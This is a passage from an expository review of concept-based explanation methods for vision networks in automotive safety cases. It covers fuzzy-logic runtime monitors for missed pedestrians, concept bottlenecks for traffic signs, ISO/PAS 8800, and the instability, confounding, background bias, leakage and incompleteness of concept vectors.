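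To judge whole images, Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the alarm values over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and took the highest average. They counted an image as faulty if pixels of missed people filled at least half of such a window. On EfficientDet, one setting of the monitor caught at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct. A stricter setting raised the share of correct alarms to at least 95% but lowered the minimum share of faulty images caught to 10%.

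The 98% is less impressive than it looks, because an alarm on every image would catch every fault, and the share of correct alarms would equal the share of faulty images. Schwalbe and colleagues put that share at 27.7% without naming a detector, but this cannot be right for EfficientDet. They report that, for EfficientDet, the monitor ranks a faulty image above a sound one at best about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If 27.7% of the images were faulty, the 98% setting would imply a rate of at least 73%. Their other scores fit with about 60% of images being faulty, in which case an alarm on every image would do roughly as well as the 98% setting.

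For Mask R-CNN, the best F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was about 0.47. If 27.7% of the images were faulty, raising an alarm on every image would score 0.43. The strict setting on EfficientDet is the best evidence that a broken rule often indicates a real miss.

Fuzzy logic helped mainly when nobody had tuned the alarm threshold. At the default of 0.5, the best fuzzy version had an F1 score of 0.59 on EfficientDet, compared with 0.42 for ordinary logic. With tuned thresholds, both reached about 0.75. Schwalbe and colleagues also tried the reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, to find boxes that contained no person. Such boxes were rare, and the best F1 score was about 0.25.

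The method was also useful for debugging. Among the images that broke the rule most clearly, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN drew overly small boxes around people partly covered by an object. Engineers could add such images to the training data.

A safety case could use the monitor before release to check the network's logic, and on the road to catch remaining faults. But the monitor can detect a missed pedestrian only if the network registered a body part and then failed to report a person. If the network did not register the pedestrian at all, the concept models find nothing and the monitor raises no alarm. Schwalbe and colleagues add that a broken rule need not mean an error, and that rules based on typical anatomy may lead to unfair safety guarantees. *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*,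 the University of Lübeck's later description of a student project, leaves open how effectively the method uncovers errors, because researchers had tried it only on a very small setup.

### Searching for broken rules

A monitor can detect a rule violation only when an image happens to trigger one. In 2025, Dankworth and colleagues proposed searching for such images deliberately. They build on adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image until the network gives a wrong answer. Their attack aims specifically for answers that break a rule, such as "if it is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". It succeeds if the network still registers red and octagonal but no longer reports a stop sign.

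Existing attack techniques can do this with little change, because fuzzy logic turns the rule into a number that they can reduce step by step. Dankworth and colleagues also prove that the wrong outputs counted as successes are a subset of those counted in an ordinary attack on the same class. They expect this to make the search more efficient and the resulting images more useful for retraining, but the 2025 paper contains only plans for experiments.

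In a safety case, a successful attack would be a concrete counterexample to a requirement, but a failed attack would not prove that the requirement always holds. A successful attack can also be ambiguous, because the fault may lie with the concept model rather than the network's logic. For example, the attack may have turned the sign grey while the concept model still detects red. Dankworth and colleagues suspect that concepts are easier to attack than logic.

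### A safety case built on a concept bottleneck

In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument for networks with built-in concepts. The researchers, from Humboldt University of Berlin, the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and a technical university in Ingolstadt, believed they were the first to use concept-based models in safety argumentation. They did not cite Schwalbe and Schels, whose 2020 safety case already had a place for concept analysis.

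Their example is a system that hands control back to the driver at roadworks, so missing a roadworks sign is dangerous. They describe 43 classes of traffic sign with 43 concepts for colour, border, shape, numbers and symbols. They then require the network to find enough of the roadworks signs and enough of the white backgrounds, red borders, triangles and construction symbols on them. While the car is driving, simple rules can flag implausible results, such as a sign without a shape.

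The concepts made errors easier to trace. In the test, the best bottleneck model misclassified one roadworks sign as a yield sign because it had recognised everything except the construction symbol. In another test, the model never gave a wrong answer when all its concepts were right, but for 57 of the 12,630 images it gave the right answer despite at least one wrong concept, which makes its explanations less trustworthy.

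The bottleneck model was less accurate than an ordinary network. Over 50 training runs, it averaged 97.34%, compared with 99.06%, so it made nearly three times as many errors. It also found about 2% fewer of the roadworks signs on average. An engineer would have better evidence about the classifier, but would have to show that the rules and the closer analysis make up for the extra errors. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their decision to pass on each concept as a strict yes or no, and expect further tuning to narrow it. They also warn that concepts for pedestrians are much harder to define than those for traffic signs.

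### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of explanations

Since 2024, AI in road vehicles has had its own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, which complements ISO 26262. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), development under ISO/PAS 8800 begins with a safety assurance argument and safety requirements for the AI system. Schwalbe and Schels also start from the argument, then look for methods that can supply the evidence.

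The main text of ISO/PAS 8800 requires a safety analysis that identifies how a triggering condition leads to an error in the AI system and how that error can spread. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) report in *Output Type Before Quality* that one of the specification's annexes lists explainability as a safety-related property. The specification does not prescribe concept analysis or any other method of explanation.

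Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA derived 19 criteria from this and three other safety publications and applied them to six explanation methods, which did not include concept analysis. They interpret the required chain of cause and effect strictly, as a claim about what would happen if someone intervened on the cause, and acknowledge that other interpretations would favour causal methods less. Under the strict interpretation, an overlap score for "eye" would not be enough to explain a missed pedestrian, because it does not connect the eye with the detector's decision. TCAV comes closer because it estimates how a small change in the concept would affect the output.

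The fuzzy-logic monitor better fits Schwalbe and colleagues' runtime criteria, which require a signal that the car can compute while driving and that can reveal anomalies. The monitor needs only one pass through the network, and they describe the extra computation as negligible.

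## Weaknesses the review named in 2022 and what later studies found

A concept model is useful as safety evidence only if it accurately represents the network. In the review's chapter on open challenges, Schwalbe warns that linear concept vectors are unstable and "overconfident", and that a list of concepts may be incomplete. Elsewhere, Schwalbe briefly mentions leakage, where a concept bottleneck passes on information beyond its named concepts. Schwalbe says little about the possibility that a single vector is too crude to represent a concept, which later became a main subject of Schwalbe's research.

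### Vectors that change between training runs

A linear classifier can often separate the same examples in many ways. Suppose a layer has two filters, whose outputs are (2, 2) and (3, 3) for two images with eyes and (0, 0) for an image without eyes. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a bias of −1, both classify all three images correctly, but they are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. When a layer has 160,000 numbers and there are only a hundred training images, the vectors can differ in far more ways. Schwalbe calls this instability inherent because the classifier's boundary depends strongly on the few examples that support it.

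The review lists significance tests as one safeguard and also recommends ensembling, which means training several concept models and combining them, as Rabold and colleagues had done. It describes the significance test that Kim and colleagues built into TCAV and a 2021 test by Pfau and colleagues, which checks whether the network's answer is more sensitive to the concept vector than to random noise. But a vector can pass a significance test and still vary a good deal between runs, so an auditor also needs to know how much it varies.

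In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) measured the stability of concept vectors in three object detectors and three classifiers. They trained each concept vector 15 times from different starting conditions. Their stability score multiplies the average F1 score for telling the concept from other concepts by the average cosine similarity between the 15 vectors. A score near 1 means the vectors distinguish the concept well and point in nearly the same direction.

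The size of the vector mattered most. TCAV normally uses one weight for every number in the layer's output, but averaging each activation map into a single number first leaves only one weight per filter. In the first layer tested of YOLOv5, a fast object detector, the averaged vectors scored 0.732 and the full-size ones 0.199. Neither accuracy nor agreement between vectors was a sufficient measure by itself. In the seventh YOLOv5 layer tested, the full-size vectors had an F1 score of 0.941, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.664. In the last ResNet layer tested, vectors that kept the positions but averaged over the filters agreed almost perfectly (0.976), but their F1 score was only 0.423.

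Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 examples per concept, and settle on 60 in their conclusion. Some concepts in BRODEN have far fewer. The researchers also tested the stability of the gradients behind the TCAV score by averaging them over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image. This changed the sign of at most about 10% of the local scores, so unstable gradients seem to be a smaller problem than unstable vectors.

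The study tests repeatability under favourable conditions. For the detectors, the examples of each concept came from the same 100 image patches, pasted onto random noise. The vectors might differ more if another team collected its own street photographs.

Unstable concept vectors limit what an auditor can conclude in a safety case. The claim that a layer contains information about eyes depends on the concept model's score, so it can remain true even if the vector changes. But the claim that "arm" lies closer to "leg" than to "street light" depends on the vectors' directions and needs support from repeated training. Schwalbe also compared directions when testing size invariance, but used vectors with one weight per filter, which are the more stable kind.

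### Information the network has but does not use

A concept model can detect information that a layer contains but the rest of the network does not use, which is why Kim and colleagues developed TCAV. Schwalbe reports that Goyal and colleagues showed linear models like TCAV to be mostly "overconfident". Schwalbe suggests confidence calibration, which adjusts a model's confidence scores to match how often it is right.

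*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) showed that TCAV can overstate how much a concept matters when the concept and the class tend to occur together in the data, a problem known as confounding. The paper did not test confidence, and calibration would not fix confounding, because a concept model can be perfectly calibrated about whether a bar in an image is green even when the network does not use colour to classify the image.

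They define the causal concept effect as the change in the network's average output f(I) when someone adds or removes the concept C and leaves the rest of the image I alone:

effect = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

The "do" marks an intervention. Comparing photographs that happen to contain eyes with photographs that don't would mix the effect of the eyes with the effects of everything that usually appears with them.

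In Goyal and colleagues' simplest experiment, each image shows one bar, and the network classifies it as horizontal or vertical. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's answer, so colour had zero effect, yet TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the maximum. Goyal and colleagues suspect the correlation caused the high score. If most green examples are vertical, a vector trained to find "green" will probably point partly towards "vertical". Since TCAV ignores the size of the local scores, even a slight tilt in that direction could produce a high score.

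They found the same pattern in photographs with a pasted object and in portraits of celebrities:

| Task | Concept | Share with the concept in each class | Causal effect | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical bar | red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Horizontal or vertical bar | red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Bathroom or shower | pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Bathroom or shower | pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
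| Woman or man | blonde hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 (estimated) | 0.76 |
| Woman or man | blonde hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 (estimated) | 1.00 |

The two measures have different scales, and a TCAV score of 0.5 is neutral, so the gap between the columns somewhat exaggerates the error. Still, an auditor who saw 0.76 for the bars would wrongly conclude that the network uses colour.

The causal effect is easy to measure when one can redraw the bar in another colour. For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a variational auto-encoder to generate pairs of images that differ only in the concept. When it generated both images, the estimates were mostly close to the true effect, such as 0.59 for a true effect of 0.58. When it altered an existing image, the estimate for the same case was 0.30, and in another case 0.04 for a true effect of 0.39. Removing the eyes from pedestrians without changing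 anything else would probably be even harder.

The review lists two improvements to the TCAV score. Normalized bidirectional relevance (NBR), which Graziani and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes the size of the local scores into account:

NBR = R² · μ / σ

Here μ is the mean of the local scores for a class, σ is their standard deviation, and R² measures how well the concept model predicts the concept. With R² = 0.6, μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, the NBR is 1.2. If the scores vary more, with σ = 0.4, it drops to 0.3. Making every local score in the first example a hundred times smaller would leave the NBR at 1.2, because μ and σ would shrink by the same factor. A tiny but consistent influence can therefore look important.

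The counterfactual explanation score (CES), which Abid and Zou proposed in 2021, replaces the derivative with an actual step of length δ along the concept vector v. In the notation of the TCAV score:

CES(x) = h_k(g(x) + δv) − h_k(g(x))

This does measure size, but the original step length was 10,000, which may move the layer's output far from anything a real image would produce. Both scores also still use the original concept vector. If the vector for "green" partly represents "vertical", both scores will mix the two concepts, so neither replaces an intervention on the image.

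Because of this weakness, an overlap score or a TCAV score alone cannot establish that a detector relies on a concept. That claim needs an intervention, which ISO/PAS 8800 would also require under Priyadershi and colleagues' strict reading. The weakness affects the fuzzy-logic monitor less, because the monitor checks only whether the body parts and the detected people agree, regardless of how the detector found the people.

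### One vector for near and distant cars

Most methods in the review give each concept a single vector, which works well if the network encodes all examples of the concept similarly. Suppose a network encodes near cars along (1, 0) and distant cars along (0, 1), and 80% of the training examples are near. The average vector is (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine similarity is 0.97 with the near cars and 0.24 with the distant ones, so the vector for "car" represents distant cars poorly.

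The review does not discuss this directly, though it suggests clustering for labelled concepts as a research direction. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, which Schwalbe co-wrote, takes up the idea. It uses Net2Vec's approach to train one vector per image, which separates the concept from the background in that image alone. An analyst can then cluster the vectors. A concept that splits into several clusters has sub-concepts, and clusters that mix concepts suggest that the network confuses them. The mean of each cluster serves as a concept vector for that group.

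Tests on six networks produced both patterns. For example, "car" split into near, middle-distance and distant cars, and the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. Across the experiments, more than 20% of a vector's immediate neighbours belonged to a different concept. Some of this overlap comes from the labels, because annotators may mark the same vehicle as a car and as a truck. The study found that training on as few as 50 to 100 images together averages out the smaller sub-concepts, so an ordinary concept vector would not show any of this.

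Each local vector is trained on a single image and may not work on others, so a good score on that image is weak evidence about the network in general. Local vectors are better suited to finding groups that deserve a separate test, such as particular kinds of pedestrian. A safety claim about "pedestrians" then covers only the kinds that the auditor has checked separately.

### When the concept model learns the background

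Every concept model learns to distinguish the concept from its surroundings in the training images. If foxes always appear in fields, grass becomes evidence for "fox". Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested for this by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto ten kinds of background, including roads, fields, forests and machinery. For more than 50 concepts and seven networks, they compared the overlap score on each kind of background with the score on random backgrounds.

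For Net2Vec, road backgrounds lowered the score by 9.7% for street signs, 6.8% for cars and 2.3% for people. These are relative changes, so a 9.7% drop would turn an overlap of 0.45 into about 0.41. Machinery backgrounds lowered the score for cars much more, by 27.5%.

The paper's main warning is about animals on roads, but its own figures support this only weakly. On road backgrounds, the Net2Vec score fell by 0.9% for red foxes and 0.1% for horses, and rose slightly for wild boars, cows and sheep. The results for cars and street signs are more worrying but harder to interpret, because a road photograph may contain real cars and signs that nobody labelled, and correctly detecting them lowers a concept model's score. Schwalbe and colleagues filtered out backgrounds where a classifier recognised the concept, and argue that such labelling errors cannot fully explain the drops.

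Concept models trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds did better on new backgrounds and lost little or no performance on the original photographs. One pasted version of each training image was enough. Retraining this way also helps to locate the source of the bias. If performance no longer drops on a new background, the bias came from the concept's training images, but if it still drops, the network itself may encode the concept differently on that background.

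It is not yet known whether such a bias makes the network fail. Schwalbe and colleagues measured how well concept models found the objects, not whether the detectors missed them. In the safety case, the bias means that a claim about "eye" or "person" can cover only the backgrounds tested. The bias matters more for a monitor in a moving car, because a concept model that works less well on roads may fail to raise an alarm there.

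### Leakage through a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model is supposed to base its answer only on named concepts, but its units usually pass on numbers rather than a plain yes or no. The unit for "bone spur" might give 0.91 for one knee and 0.97 for another. Both mean yes, but the later layers could use the difference as a signal of something else about the knee, such as how narrow the joint is. Joint training encourages this, because extra information that reduces the error on the answer also reduces the total error.

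Schwalbe covers the problem in two sentences, citing *Promises and pitfalls of black-box concept learning models* by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021). According to Schwalbe, they showed that correlations between concepts let a bottleneck carry extra information that may mean nothing to people. This extra information may partly explain why Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bird model made fewer errors than their independently trained one.

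Rounding each concept to yes or no, as Costa de Araujo and colleagues did for traffic signs, reduces leakage with some loss of accuracy. It removes the information carried by the decimals but does not remove all leakage. A row of 43 yes-or-no units can form about 8.8 trillion patterns, and a network could use incorrect but informative ones as a code. Independent training also helps because it uses the true concept labels, which contain no such code.

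Researchers still consider leakage a problem. Schwalbe and colleagues note in their 2025 study that networks with built-in concepts need special care to avoid it, and *Local Concept Embeddings* mentions it among the criticisms of such networks. A concept model attached to a finished detector does not have this problem, because the detector's answer does not pass through the concept model. Converting the detector into a bottleneck afterwards brings the problem back.

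Leakage narrows the safety claim for a bottleneck model and also weakens the reason for accepting its lower accuracy, which is that an engineer can trace each answer to concepts with known meanings. If the answer also depends on information hidden in the concept units, that tracing may be wrong even when every concept prediction is correct. Engineers can check for leakage with concept intervention, which means correcting the concept predictions and seeing how the answers change. If the corrections make the answers worse, the later layers have probably been using other information in those units.

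### Concepts missing from the list

An engineer who tests whether a pedestrian detector has learned the concepts of eyes, arms and legs learns nothing about concepts not on that list. The review describes a test of whether such a list is complete, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2020. The test inserts a bottleneck between two layers of the trained network, so that only the scores for the chosen concepts pass through, and trains a linear connection from these scores to the next layer. The loss in performance shows how much the concepts fail to cover. If a detector finds 90% of pedestrians normally and 80% through the bottleneck, the concepts leave out something the detector needs for the other 10 percentage points.

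The test cannot show what is missing, which could be the outline of a coat, a pushchair or the pavement under the person's feet. Schwalbe asks the same question about labelled concepts, "what concepts are still missing?", and leaves it open. It can never be answered from a list of labels, because the labels cover only what someone thought of. Schwalbe adds that finding a minimal set is also hard, since the concepts depend on one another and different sets may work equally well.

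A good result can also mislead, for much the same reason as leakage. In a layer with 256 filters, the scores of any 256 linearly independent vectors at a cell contain all the information in the filter outputs, so a linear connection can restore the original output exactly. The test would show no loss even if the vectors were random and meaningless. The result is informative only when the list of concepts is short and their vectors have passed their own tests.

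Concept mining can suggest candidates for the list. Mikriukov and colleagues used a method based on matrix factorization to mine concepts from 2,679 image regions showing people. They inspected 30 candidates from three layers of YOLOv5 and chose three, which they labelled "legs", "head" and "torso", for their experiments. Several candidates appeared in more than one layer. Mining saved labelling work, but an engineer would have listed the three chosen concepts anyway.

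Sparse autoencoders, a later form of concept mining, are helper networks that learn to reproduce a layer's output using a large set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Each unit is a candidate concept, so the search can go well beyond the concepts people would list. The error in the reproduced output measures how much the units fail to capture. But someone still has to work out what each unit means, and a small error doesn't guarantee that the names are right. The method also doesn't establish that every concept has been found.

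An incomplete list of concepts therefore undermines a claim that a network uses only approved concepts. The face rule that Rabold and colleagues extracted uses only three concepts and is incomplete in this way. A claim about one specific requirement, such as that the network must report a person wherever it detects an eye, does not need a complete list.
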